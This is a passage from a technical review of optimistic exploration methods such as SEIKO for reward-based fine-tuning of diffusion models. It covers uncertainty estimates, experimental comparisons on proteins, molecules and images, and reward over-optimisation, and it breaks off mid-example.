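The guarantee also holds without the second penalty, since β = 0 is the easiest case of the proof. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, reweights a fixed reference model by exp(r/α), where r is the latest optimistic reward. They prove that its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas an average regret of d/√K gives a total that grows as √K.

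The improvement comes from the KL penalty. The penalised objective is flat near the best distribution, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective achieved by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The shortfall in one round is at most (4/α)·(average of w²), compared with 2·(average of w) in the proof above. With w = 0.1 for every sample and α = 0.5, this is 0.08 instead of 0.2. But the new bound is smaller only when w is below α/2. With α = 0.01, the widths would have to be below 0.005, which few laboratories could afford.

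So the reasons to penalise distance from the previous model are practical ones, such as averaging out errors in r̂ and keeping each update small.

### Why α has to be positive

Setting α = 0 in SEIKO's schedule also sets β to 0 in every round, which removes both penalties. The best model would then produce only the samples with the highest r̂ + w, whether or not they are feasible. Outside the feasible region, the true reward is 0 and nothing ensures that w is accurate, so the model could use all its queries on invalid designs. A fixed positive β would still exclude truly impossible samples, but it would constrain the model less as the rewards from successive rounds add up.

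A large α causes a different problem. A model that always produces one design incurs a penalty of α·log(1/p), where p is the design's probability under the pre-trained model. For a one-in-a-million design, log(1/p) is 13.8, so the penalty is only 0.14 at α = 0.01 but 6.9 at α = 0.5. The larger penalty far exceeds the maximum reward of 1, so a model that had found this design and produced nothing else would count as a failure under J.

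Uehara and colleagues typically assume that α is very small, and they use 0.00001 to score their results. Rare designs therefore keep almost all of their reward in J, but J barely penalises a model for producing samples that are very unlikely under the pre-trained model.

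## How is the uncertainty measured, and can it be trusted?

SEIKO's guarantee requires the confidence width w(x) to be large enough for every feasible sample, but a width that is much too large wastes queries. Uehara and colleagues compute w(x) with either a formula for linear models or an ensemble of networks. Other options are Gaussian processes and networks that output an interval.

### The linear formula on a network's last layer

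The last step of a typical reward network is linear. The earlier layers turn a sample x into d numbers, its features φ(x), and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If we treat the features as fixed, only the weights are unknown, and the width is

w(x) = C · min(1, √(φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)))

A = Σ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ + λI

The sum in A runs over all samples labelled so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that keeps A invertible. The square root is the unscaled width, and the multiplier C converts it into units of reward. This formula extends the one for a single unknown slope, |x|·√(c_R / Σxᵢ²), to several features.

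Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the laboratory has labelled nine samples, all with features (1, 0). Each sample adds 1 to the first diagonal entry of A, so A has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

| Features of the new sample | Unscaled width |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), like the nine labelled samples | √(1/10) = 0.32 |
| (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions | √(0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 0.74 |
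| (0, 1), the untried direction | √(1/1) = 1.0 |

One label in the untried direction would reduce the width there from 1.0 to 0.71, while a tenth label in the familiar direction would reduce the width there only from 0.32 to 0.30.

The formula uses the positions of the labelled samples but not their labels, so the widths are the same whether the linear model fits the nine labels perfectly or badly.

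The calculation also takes little compute. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a Bayesian version needs one pass through the network plus a multiplication by a d × d matrix. With d = 4,000 features, the matrix step takes about 16 million multiplications, which is far less work than a pass through a network with billions of weights.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses a similarity score between pairs of samples instead of a list of features, and assumes that similar samples have similar rewards. Suppose a new sample has similarity s to the nine identical labelled ones, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. With the same noise setting as above, its unscaled width is

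√(1 − 0.9·s²)

This gives 0.32 for s = 1, 0.74 for s = 0.71 and 1.0 for s = 0. These values match the linear formula because a weighted sum of features is the special case where the similarity of two samples is φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). With other similarity scores, the reward can be nonlinear.

The hard part is choosing a similarity score that makes sense for images or proteins. Uehara and colleagues mention Gaussian processes as an extension of their linear example, but write that such classical methods struggle with data this complicated. One could define similarity using a pre-trained network's features, but this again assumes that those features are good enough.

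### The maximum over an ensemble

For general neural networks, Uehara and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They draw n labels at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They repeat this several times and train a separate network, or head, on each resampled dataset. The heads give similar scores where labels are dense, because losing some labels changes little there, but they extrapolate differently far from the labels.

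SEIKO uses the highest score from any head as the optimistic reward, so it doesn't have to compute w separately. If three heads score a protein at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, its optimistic reward is 0.9, which is 0.3 above their average. SEIKO uses three heads for proteins and molecules and four for images. If the heads' scores are independent and normally distributed, the maximum is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for three heads and 1.03 for four, so adding a head increases the average bonus even if the standard deviation stays the same.

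This bound is fairly weak even under ideal conditions. If each head is equally likely to land above or below the true reward, independently of the others, the bound fails whenever all the heads land below it, which happens one time in eight with three heads and one time in sixteen with four. SEIKO's theory requires a stronger guarantee, because the bound has to hold for all feasible samples at once.

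The ensemble spread also needs scaling. *UNIQ* (2026) uses this spread to penalise uncertain choices. It describes the spread as a reliable sign of missing data but notes that its scale depends on the task. A spread of 0.1 might correspond to typical errors of 0.1 in one problem and 0.5 in another.

### Networks that output an interval

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network to output several quantiles of the reward. For the 90% quantile, the training loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the output is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. This loss is lowest when 90% of labels fall below the output. The median serves as the fitted reward.

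They then adjust the intervals on held-out labels, a technique called conformal prediction. The quantiles divide the reward scale into bins that should be equally likely to contain the label. For each held-out sample, they find the smallest number k such that the narrowest block of k neighbouring bins contains its label. With 999 held-out labels and a 90% target, they use the 900th smallest of these numbers as the block size for every new sample. If new samples come from the same source as the held-out ones, their labels fall inside the interval at least 90% of the time.

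But this interval has to cover noisy labels, so unlike w(x), it stays wide wherever readers disagree, no matter how many ratings are collected. Using its width as an exploration bonus would keep sending queries to samples whose average rating is already well known. Pan and colleagues use it to give uncertain answers less weight during tuning, which suits it better.

### The bonus in theory and in practice

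For the linear formula to be a proven bound, Uehara and colleagues' appendix requires the multiplier

C = B√λ + σ·√(2·log(1/δ) + d·log(1 + K·B²/(dλ)))

B limits the length of both the feature vector and the vector of true weights, σ is the noise level, K is the number of labels and δ is the allowed chance of failure. In the two-feature example, with B = σ = λ = 1, nine labels and 95% confidence,

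C = 1 + √(5.99 + 3.41) = 4.07

So w is 1.3 in the familiar direction and 4.1 in the untried one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither bound rules out any reward in that range. Reducing w to 0.1 in the familiar direction would take about 3,100 labels there.

In their protein and molecule experiments, Uehara and colleagues set C to 0.002, about 2,000 times smaller than 4.07. For images, they used C = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. Kang and colleagues kept both image values in their 2025 follow-up.

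This comparison is rough because features, rewards and noise differ in scale between the example and the experiments. Most of the 4.07 comes from noise. Without noise, the formula reduces to B√λ. Aesthetic scores go up to 10, so B has to be at least 3.2, which gives C = 0.1 at λ = 0.001. The value used for images is then still ten times too small for a proven bound, but the gap is much smaller than with noise included.

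The linear formula caps the bonus w at C. By SEIKO's closed form, one round's bonus therefore raises the probability of an untried sample, relative to a well-measured sample with the same fitted reward, by a factor of at most exp(C/β). If the sample stays untried, this effect can build up over four rounds.

| Experiment | C | β | Largest effect in one round | Largest effect over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
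| Proteins | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1.22 times | 2.2 times |
| Molecules | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.7 times | 55 times |
| Images | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 times | 1.04 times |

Under the printed formula and settings, the bonus could hardly have affected the image model. The effect could be larger if the code leaves out the cap. At λ = 0.001, an untried direction with features of length 1 has an unscaled width of 32, so without the cap the bonus would be 0.32, which makes a sample 1.37 times as likely in one round.

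The ensemble version has no such multiplier. If three heads differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, taking their maximum adds about 0.085, more than forty times the largest bonus the linear formula allows for proteins. SEIKO's two versions may therefore explore to very different degrees. In both, the size of the bonus depends on settings that the experimenters chose and that the proof doesn't cover.

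### How well do the estimators do on held-out data?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four estimators for reward models that score a language model's answers:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that all use the features of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change the language model's own layers
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random features 20 times and measures how much the score varies
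- a Bayesian linear head, which applies a version of the linear formula to the last layer

The researchers trained these on three sets of human or automatic comparisons, with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The base models had from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Some were general language models, and others had already been trained as reward models on 26 million comparisons.

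Two of the measures assess calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose that for a large group of answer pairs, a model gives a 70% chance that people prefer the first answer, and people prefer it in 60% of the pairs. The gap is 0.1, and the expected calibration error averages such gaps over all groups. A similar measure for the interval counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside it. If the upper bound is 80%, an observed frequency of 85% gives an error of 0.05, but 75% gives none. An interval can therefore get a perfect score just by being very wide.

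To penalise useless intervals, *RewardUQ* also checks whether the reward intervals of the two answers overlap. If they don't, it counts the prediction as confident. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and subtracts confident wrong ones. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and ranks 20 wrongly, five of them confidently. Its score is

40/(80 + 0.2·20) − 5/(20 + 0.2·80) = 0.34

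The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The two methods that use frozen features did much better on base models that had already been trained as reward models. On general language models, they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which involve training the language model itself.

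Calibration errors were mostly below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for intervals, with a sharp rise for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-weight model. This is encouraging, but the intervals depend on multipliers fixed in advance, at 2 for the small-network ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the linear head. A smaller multiplier makes more predictions count as confident, whether right or wrong, so the ranking partly reflects these choices.

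The linear head's intervals are also narrower than its theory implies. A Bayesian calculation would give each comparison a weight of at most 1/4 in the matrix A. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving these weights out to save computation, which makes the intervals at most half as wide as they should be wherever the data outweigh λ. With the multiplier of 0.5, the interval then extends at most a quarter of the Bayesian standard deviation to each side. If the calculation's normal approximation is accurate, it contains the true reward at most 20% of the time.

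Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which causes another problem for ensembles. Two heads can agree on every comparison while one scores every answer 3 points higher, and that gap would look like high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that keeps each head's scores centred near zero. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also notes that the usual training method uses the same label whether an annotator is 51% or 99% sure, and that losing this information worsens calibration. It recommends keeping the annotators' stated confidence.

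Pan and colleagues used a different test. They ranked test samples by uncertainty, kept the more certain half and measured how well each method predicted the scores in it. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
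| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Their method had the highest R² on all three datasets, slightly above the best earlier method and well above the ensemble. But R² also depends on how much the scores in the chosen half vary. On HelpSteer, for example, dropout had a lower squared error than one of the methods that reached an R² of 0.527.

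The test uses only the ranking of the samples. Doubling every interval would leave the results unchanged, so they don't show whether the intervals are the right size. An exploration bonus depends on both the ranking and the size, because intervals of the wrong size lead to too much or too little exploration even when the ranking is good.

### When no function in the class is right

All the guarantees for w assume that the model class contains the true reward, at least on feasible samples. If it doesn't, the interval can shrink around a wrong value.

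Suppose a dye has a brightness of 0.5 at dose 1 and 0.2 at dose 2, and the learner fits r′(x) = θx, where x is the dose. With equally many labels at both doses, the best slope is 0.18, so the fitted rewards are 0.18 at dose 1 and 0.36 at dose 2. The learner therefore ranks dose 2 higher, although dose 1 is brighter. More labels don't help, because any positive slope gives dose 2 the higher reward. The bonus is also larger at dose 2, since the width is proportional to x.

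A neural network can easily fit both doses, but the last-layer formula still takes the features as given. If the features leave out something that affects the reward, no choice of final weights can make up for it.

The image experiments are unusually favourable for fitting the reward. Their "true" reward is an automatic aesthetic score, which a small network computes from the features of CLIP, a widely used image model. Kang and colleagues' fitted reward is also a small network on CLIP features, so it can almost certainly fit the true reward well. There is no such assurance when the true reward comes from a laboratory assay.

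### When every ensemble member makes the same mistake

An ensemble's spread shows only the errors on which its members differ. Resampling the labels and varying the starting weights creates some differences, but the members still share a data source, an architecture and often the same frozen features. If CLIP's features barely change when a hand has an extra finger, all the heads trained on them will give a six-fingered hand nearly the same score as a normal one. The spread will be small even though all the scores may be wrong.

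Suppose each head's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical error is then 0.32, but the spread between heads is only about 0.1. Adding more heads would give a more precise estimate of the individual part but no information about the shared part.

*RewardUQ* tries to keep its heads different by penalising them for moving away from their random starting weights. This helps only with the part of the error that is specific to each head. The paper's results depend strongly on the base model, as we would expect if the features the heads share were a major source of error, but the experiments don't measure this directly.

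### When tuning moves the samples

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new samples come from the same source as the calibration data. Fine-tuning breaks this condition because its purpose is to change which samples the model produces. Kang and colleagues write that imperfect reward proxies typically drive models out of distribution. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during tuning may make their intervals less reliable.

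Selecting for high scores can push coverage far below its target, even if the tuned model produces no new kinds of samples. Suppose the intervals miss the true reward for 100 of 1,000 samples, as a 90% target allows. A tuned model might concentrate on the ten samples with the highest scores. All ten could be among the 100 misses, because badly overestimated samples are more likely to have top scores.

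There is some evidence that the estimators respond when the data change. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), uncertainty from missing data was very small for ensembles on familiar samples from the California dataset and rose sharply on shifted ones. The rise was largest for an ordinary ensemble, followed by dropout and then BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive ensemble whose members share most of their weights. But the shifted samples were not chosen for their high predicted scores, whereas tuning steers the model toward samples with high scores, including those that every head overestimates. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves tuning out of its experiments, and Pan and colleagues tested their intervals only on fixed datasets.

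Online methods can check the interval with labels they already collect. Each round, before adding the new labels on samples from the latest model to the training data, a laboratory can count how many fall within r̂ ± w, after allowing for label noise. If w is meant to hold for 95% of samples and only 300 of 500 labels fall inside, the bonus is much too small. Uehara and colleagues don't report such a check. The check would also always come a round late, because the next tuning step changes the samples again.

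## Does optimism find better samples than fitting a reward and optimising it?

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on proteins, molecules and images, and it beat plain reward fitting on all three with the same number of queries. But SEIKO differs from plain reward fitting in several ways, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from optimism. In one of SEIKO's two versions, the exploration bonus was so small that it probably contributed little.

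### Proteins, molecules and images

In each task, the "true" reward came from a network already trained on a large labelled dataset. The fine-tuning methods had access to its scores only through a limited number of queries.

For proteins, the network predicted the brightness of variants of a green fluorescent protein, with a budget of 2,000 queries. For molecules, it predicted QED, a rating from 0 to 1 of how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. The pre-trained model had learned from about 249,000 compounds in ZINC, a public database, and the budget was 10,000 queries in four batches of 2,500.

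The image task used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 15,360 queries. The reward was a score from the LAION Aesthetics Predictor, a network trained on more than 400,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The prompts were animal names, and the tests used six that were not used in training, such as snail and octopus.

SEIKO ran in two versions, UCB (the linear formula) and bootstrap (the ensemble maximum). Besides plain reward fitting and greedy online learning, there were two other baselines:

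- Guidance leaves the diffusion model's weights alone. It fits a predictor to one batch of labels and uses the predictor's gradient to push each denoising step towards higher scores.
- PPO fits no reward at all. It queries the true reward of the current model's samples and makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely, with a KL penalty.

| Method | Protein score | Protein diversity | Molecule score | Molecule diversity | Image score |
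|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward fitting | 3.66 ± 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.85 | 7.22 ± 0.18 |
| Guidance | 3.62 ± 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.88 | 5.78 ± 0.28 |
| PPO | 3.63 ± 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.85 | 6.13 ± 0.33 |
| Greedy online learning | 3.62 ± 0.00 | 2.4 | 0.72 ± 0.00 | 0.74 | 6.24 ± 0.28 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 3.84 ± 0.00 | 2.6 | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.86 | 8.17 ± 0.33 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 ± 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.83 | 7.77 ± 0.12 |

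Each score is the average true reward of the tuned model's samples, minus 0.00001 times the model's KL divergence from the pre-trained model. A divergence of 1,000 would lower a score by only 0.01, so the scores are close to the average true reward. The protein and molecule scores are means of ten runs. Uehara and colleagues don't say how many runs the image scores are based on.

Both versions of SEIKO score higher than plain fitting, by more than the listed variation between runs. The difference is about 0.2 for proteins, 0.04 to 0.06 for molecules, and 0.55 to 0.95 for images. Kang and colleagues measured an average aesthetic score of 5.46 for the untuned image model on a similar set of animal prompts. If the untuned model scores roughly the same on the six test animals, plain fitting raised the score by about 1.8 points and SEIKO's UCB version by about 2.7, while guidance barely changed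 it.

PPO probably did poorly because it uses each label only to adjust the model around the labelled sample, whereas a fitted reward can also score new samples.

Protein diversity is the average number of single-letter edits between two generated proteins. The proteins have 237 positions and differed by only two or three edits on average, so every method produced near-identical proteins and explored a very small neighbourhood. For molecules, diversity is one minus a standard measure of structural similarity. In both tasks, the UCB version was slightly more diverse than plain fitting, so its higher scores did not come from producing fewer kinds of sample. The bootstrap version had the highest protein score and the lowest protein diversity. There are no diversity figures for images.

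### Greedy learning did worse than plain fitting

Greedy online learning scored below plain fitting on all three tasks, by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.98. This is surprising because the greedy method collects most of its labels on samples from its own tuned models.

The likely reason is that the greedy baseline is effectively unconstrained. Uehara and colleagues define it as SEIKO with no bonus and with β, the weight on staying near the previous round's model, set to zero. They describe this as having no KL term. SEIKO's formula would still include the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, but they list no weight for it. If they used the 0.00001 from their scoring formula, the penalty would have little effect, because a difference of only 0.001 in fitted reward would multiply one sample's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰⁰.

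In the image task, the first round of greedy learning fits r̂ to 1,024 labels, about 7% of the total. Without a KL penalty, fine-tuning against this poor fit can change the model a lot, and the next 2,048 queries are on images from the changed model. If those images are very similar, their labels do little to improve r̂ on other images. Plain fitting seems to have had no KL penalty either, but it tunes the model only once, against a reward fitted to all 15,360 labels. Greedy learning also produced the least diverse molecules of any method, which fits this explanation, although Uehara and colleagues don't test it.

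So the comparison between SEIKO and the greedy baseline changes two things together. For images, the possible combinations and their scores are:

| | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty towards the previous model | 6.24 | Not reported |
| With that penalty | Not reported | 8.17 (UCB), 7.77 (bootstrap) |

The difference between 6.24 and 8.17 could come from the bonus, the penalty or their combination. Uehara and colleagues credit the bonus, the penalty and the repeated rounds of labelling, but their paper has no experiment that separates them. The comparison with plain fitting doesn't isolate their effects either, because SEIKO also adds the repeated rounds.

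### How much could the bonus have done?

The settings suggest that most of the UCB version's gain over the greedy baseline came from the KL penalty. The UCB version finished 1.93 points above that baseline, but if the code applies the cap in the printed formula, the bonus for an image is at most 0.01. This version of SEIKO would then be almost the same as greedy learning with a KL penalty, and the bonus would only affect the choice between images with nearly equal predicted rewards. Without the cap, optimism could have mattered more.

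The bootstrap version, whose bonus was probably much larger, did slightly better than the UCB version on proteins and molecules but worse on images. If the size of the bonus mattered a lot, we would expect a larger and more consistent difference. This is weak evidence, though, because an ensemble also changes the fitted reward.

The missing experiment, using the penalty without the bonus, would be easy to run. The code released by Uehara and colleagues has commands for plain fitting, greedy learning, the UCB version, the bootstrap version and a version with Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). They give no score for the Thompson sampling version. There is no command for the penalty alone, but setting the bonus multiplier to zero in the UCB version should produce it. They ran the image task on four A100 GPUs, which many university groups could afford. If the score stayed near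 8.17, the bonus would have been unnecessary, and if it fell towards 6.24, the penalty alone would not have been enough.

### PURE's image experiment

Zhao and colleagues built a version of PURE on top of SEIKO and compared it with SEIKO on the same aesthetic task to see whether taking several measurements per run could save time. The comparison therefore doesn't test optimism.

SEIKO denoises 19,200 images and scores each one once. PURE's version also gets 19,200 scores, but it takes four from each denoising run and so needs only 4,800 runs. Both tune the diffusion model four times. Over five random seeds, PURE's version reached similar aesthetic scores in about half the training time.

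The four measurements provide less information than their number suggests. The sampler draws each one independently from four evenly spaced points in the denoising process, and each point is six times as likely as the one before it. As a result, 83% of the measurements are of the finished image, and in nearly half of the runs all four are. An automatic scorer gives the same image the same score every time, so unless the experimenters added noise, the repeats added no information. On average, a run scores only about 1.6 different states.

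PURE's version therefore did about as well as SEIKO with roughly 7,500 distinct labels instead of 19,200. This suggests that SEIKO had more labels than it needed. If so, the task is a poor test of optimism, which is supposed to help when labels are scarce.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the schedule. Four and eight updates gave nearly the same score, but the score dropped significantly with only two updates. Taking 40 measurements per run shortened training further but made the images worse, because of what they believe is the trade-off described in their theorem about taking several measurements per run. At 40 per run, the learner received only 480 finished images.

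It is unclear whether PURE's version had a bonus. Zhao and colleagues write that they use SEIKO's UCB version and build upper confidence bounds, but the update in their pseudocode maximises the fitted reward minus the two KL penalties, with no bonus. If the pseudocode is accurate, their experiment tests one of the missing combinations, the penalty without the bonus, and the result was as good as SEIKO's. Even if the text is accurate, they list a multiplier of 0.002, so with the cap in place the bonus could add at most 0.002 to an aesthetic score. SEIKO itself would then have had almost no optimism in this comparison.

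### A rerun with another solver

Kang and colleagues repeated SEIKO's image task with the same four batches of queries and six test animals. They compared SEIKO with PPO and with their own method, SQDF, which keeps SEIKO's fitted reward and bonus but updates the diffusion model differently. The figures are means over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
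|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 (0.45) | −1.35 (1.30) | 0.44 (0.15) |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 (0.18) | −1.08 (0.96) | 0.32 (0.24) |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 (0.11) | −1.69 (0.64) | 0.24 (0.13) |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 (0.15) | 1.10 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.04) |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 (0.11) | 1.14 (0.08) | 0.53 (0.02) |

SEIKO beat PPO again, this time in a separate team's experiments. The bootstrap version scored about the same as in the original paper (7.80 against 7.77), but the UCB version fell from 8.17 to 7.49, below the bootstrap version. It is therefore still unclear which uncertainty estimate is better, at least for this task.

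The KL penalty may be one reason for the fall. Kang and colleagues took SEIKO's settings from its official code and give the penalty weight as 0.01, whereas the SEIKO paper lists 1 for images. A hundredfold difference in the penalty weight could easily change the score by more than the choice of bonus does.

SQDF's aesthetic score is only 0.07 higher than that of SEIKO's bootstrap version, which is less than one standard deviation, and SQDF also had 20 tuning iterations per round to SEIKO's five. SQDF's advantage is much larger in prompt alignment, where SEIKO scored poorly on ImageReward, and in image diversity, even though both methods were optimistic about the same kind of fitted reward.

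The most relevant result on optimism is that SQDF scored 7.87 with either bonus, but Kang and colleagues include no version without one. They removed other parts of SQDF in a separate task where the method could use the true reward directly. Without the consistency model, the aesthetic score fell from 7.87 to 7.10. That drop is more than twice the gap between the two versions of SEIKO, so the method of updating the diffusion model can matter more than the choice of bonus.

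### Exploration without a bonus

*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) tests exploration more directly, in molecule design. It compares ways of tuning a generator by the score of the best molecule found so far. In one set of tests, Boltz-2, a network that predicts how molecules bind to proteins, provided the scores, and each run had ten hours of computing time.

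Online tuning clearly beat offline tuning for the same amount of computing. So the poor result for greedy learning in SEIKO's experiments is probably due to that particular baseline, not to online learning in general. Online tuning with Thompson sampling found better top molecules than online tuning alone. Plain online tuning matched or beat both variants that added a search at generation time.

This test comes closer to isolating the effect of exploration than anything in the SEIKO or PURE papers because the rest of the online method stays the same. It supports exploration guided by uncertainty, but Thompson sampling is not optimism. The reward it draws may be higher or lower than the best fit, while SEIKO always adds to the fitted reward.

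SEIKO's results are all averages, but a method that tries many unusual molecules can find one excellent candidate while its average stays mediocre. A laboratory that plans to develop only its best few candidates would care more about the top scores, where exploration may help most.

*DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explores without estimating uncertainty, by changing only how the image model generates its training samples. Image models have a guidance scale that sets how strongly the prompt steers each step. DiffExp starts with a very low scale, which gives varied compositions, and later switches to a normal one, which restores quality. It also increases the weight of one randomly chosen word in the prompt by up to 20%.

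Given the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", an ordinary tuning method, DDPO, failed to produce images with a bicycle, so it could not learn that a bicycle raises the reward and only changed the style of the picture. DiffExp emphasised "bike" in some samples, which produced images with bicycles to learn from. Across an aesthetic score and a score for matching the prompt, DiffExp needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same reward, both with DDPO and with AlignProp, which uses the reward's gradient.

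DiffExp has no confidence set, fitted reward or bonus, so it adds very little work to the underlying method. This makes it a natural method to compare with SEIKO, but Chae and colleagues compare it only with the two methods it modifies. An optimistic method should outperform this kind of undirected exploration when labels are expensive, because it can identify which unusual samples are worth querying, but none of these experiments tests this.

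### Networks in place of laboratories and viewers

All of these experiments used computed scores, with no laboratory measurements of proteins or molecules and no human ratings of images during tuning. SEIKO's protein and molecule tasks used trained predictors, the image tasks in the SEIKO, PURE and SQDF papers used automatic aesthetic scores, and the molecule-design tests used Boltz-2.

Using a network as the true reward makes good experiments possible, since it can score thousands of samples from every method with very little computation. It also makes the reward easier to learn. In the protein task, the predictor is a small network with hidden layers of 500 and 200 units, which another network should be able to approximate easily. A real protein's brightness depends on how the whole chain folds, which may be much harder to learn from 2,000 measurements.

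The protein predictor may also score some sequences too highly. Uehara and colleagues trained it on the top 33,637 of 56,086 sequences, the same ones they used for the diffusion model. If "top" means brightest, the training data contained few failures, and the predictor might give a decent score to a protein that would not fold at all. SEIKO's theory assumes that impossible designs have a true reward of zero, but a predictor gives some score to any sequence, and a method that finds sequences it scores too highly is evaluated as if those scores were correct.

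The query budgets are also large for the work these tasks imitate. The smallest, 2,000 queries for proteins, is twice the upper end of what a real protein project can measure and about three times the number of labels in Zeng and Luo's experiment. At $1.30 per human judgement, the 15,360 image queries would cost about $20,000. Uehara and colleagues give each task a single total budget, so their results don't show whether SEIKO would still outperform plain fitting after 500 queries.

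## Does optimism prevent over-optimisation of the reward or feed it?

Optimism can prevent over-optimisation or feed it, depending mostly on whether someone labels the new samples. An exploration bonus makes the tuned model favour samples whose rewards are poorly known. Measuring those samples gives labels that correct the fitted reward, but without these labels the model keeps producing such samples.

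### The rise and fall of the true reward

The first careful measurements of over-optimisation were made on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more labels than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as a stand-in for the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. The stand-in reward rose at first and then fell, while the reward from the smaller models kept rising.

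Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned and the original model. With reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

d·(a − b·log d)

and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward, it followed

d·(a − b·d)

Here a is how fast the true reward rises at first, and b is how quickly the fitted reward becomes misleading. The second curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more labels raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train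 on preferences without a separate reward model.

How far one can safely optimise depends on how many labels there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most D. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, D)

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model an answer that nobody has compared is worth only the average reward. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above that average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by less than 40%.

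Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The highest true reward each fitted model reached closely followed √log M, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both mean that returns from extra labels diminish quickly. The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. However, the theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowing the rewards, so it does not cover online methods such as SEIKO.

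Image models over-optimise too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image model for legible text in *GARDO*, and standard reinforcement learning led to noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion on HPS v2.1, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The HPS v2.1 score rose, while other preference scores and the visible quality of the images fell.

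The usual remedy is a KL penalty, but it seems mainly to delay the problem. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, rewarded image models for including the objects named in the prompt, and the backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it produced images with similar faults once they reached similar rewards. This comparison was judged by looking at images, but it agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for language models in 2022, that the penalty had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. They warned that their result could depend on their training settings.

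### Overestimates and underestimates

A fitted reward can be too high or too low, and the two errors have different consequences. Suppose a laboratory can choose among three designs.

| Design | Fitted reward r̂ | Width w | True reward r | r̂ + w | r̂ − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

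The fitted reward is about right for A, much too high for B and much too low for C. All three true rewards lie within the stated widths.

Plain reward fitting chooses B and gets 0.40. It makes no further queries, so it never finds out.

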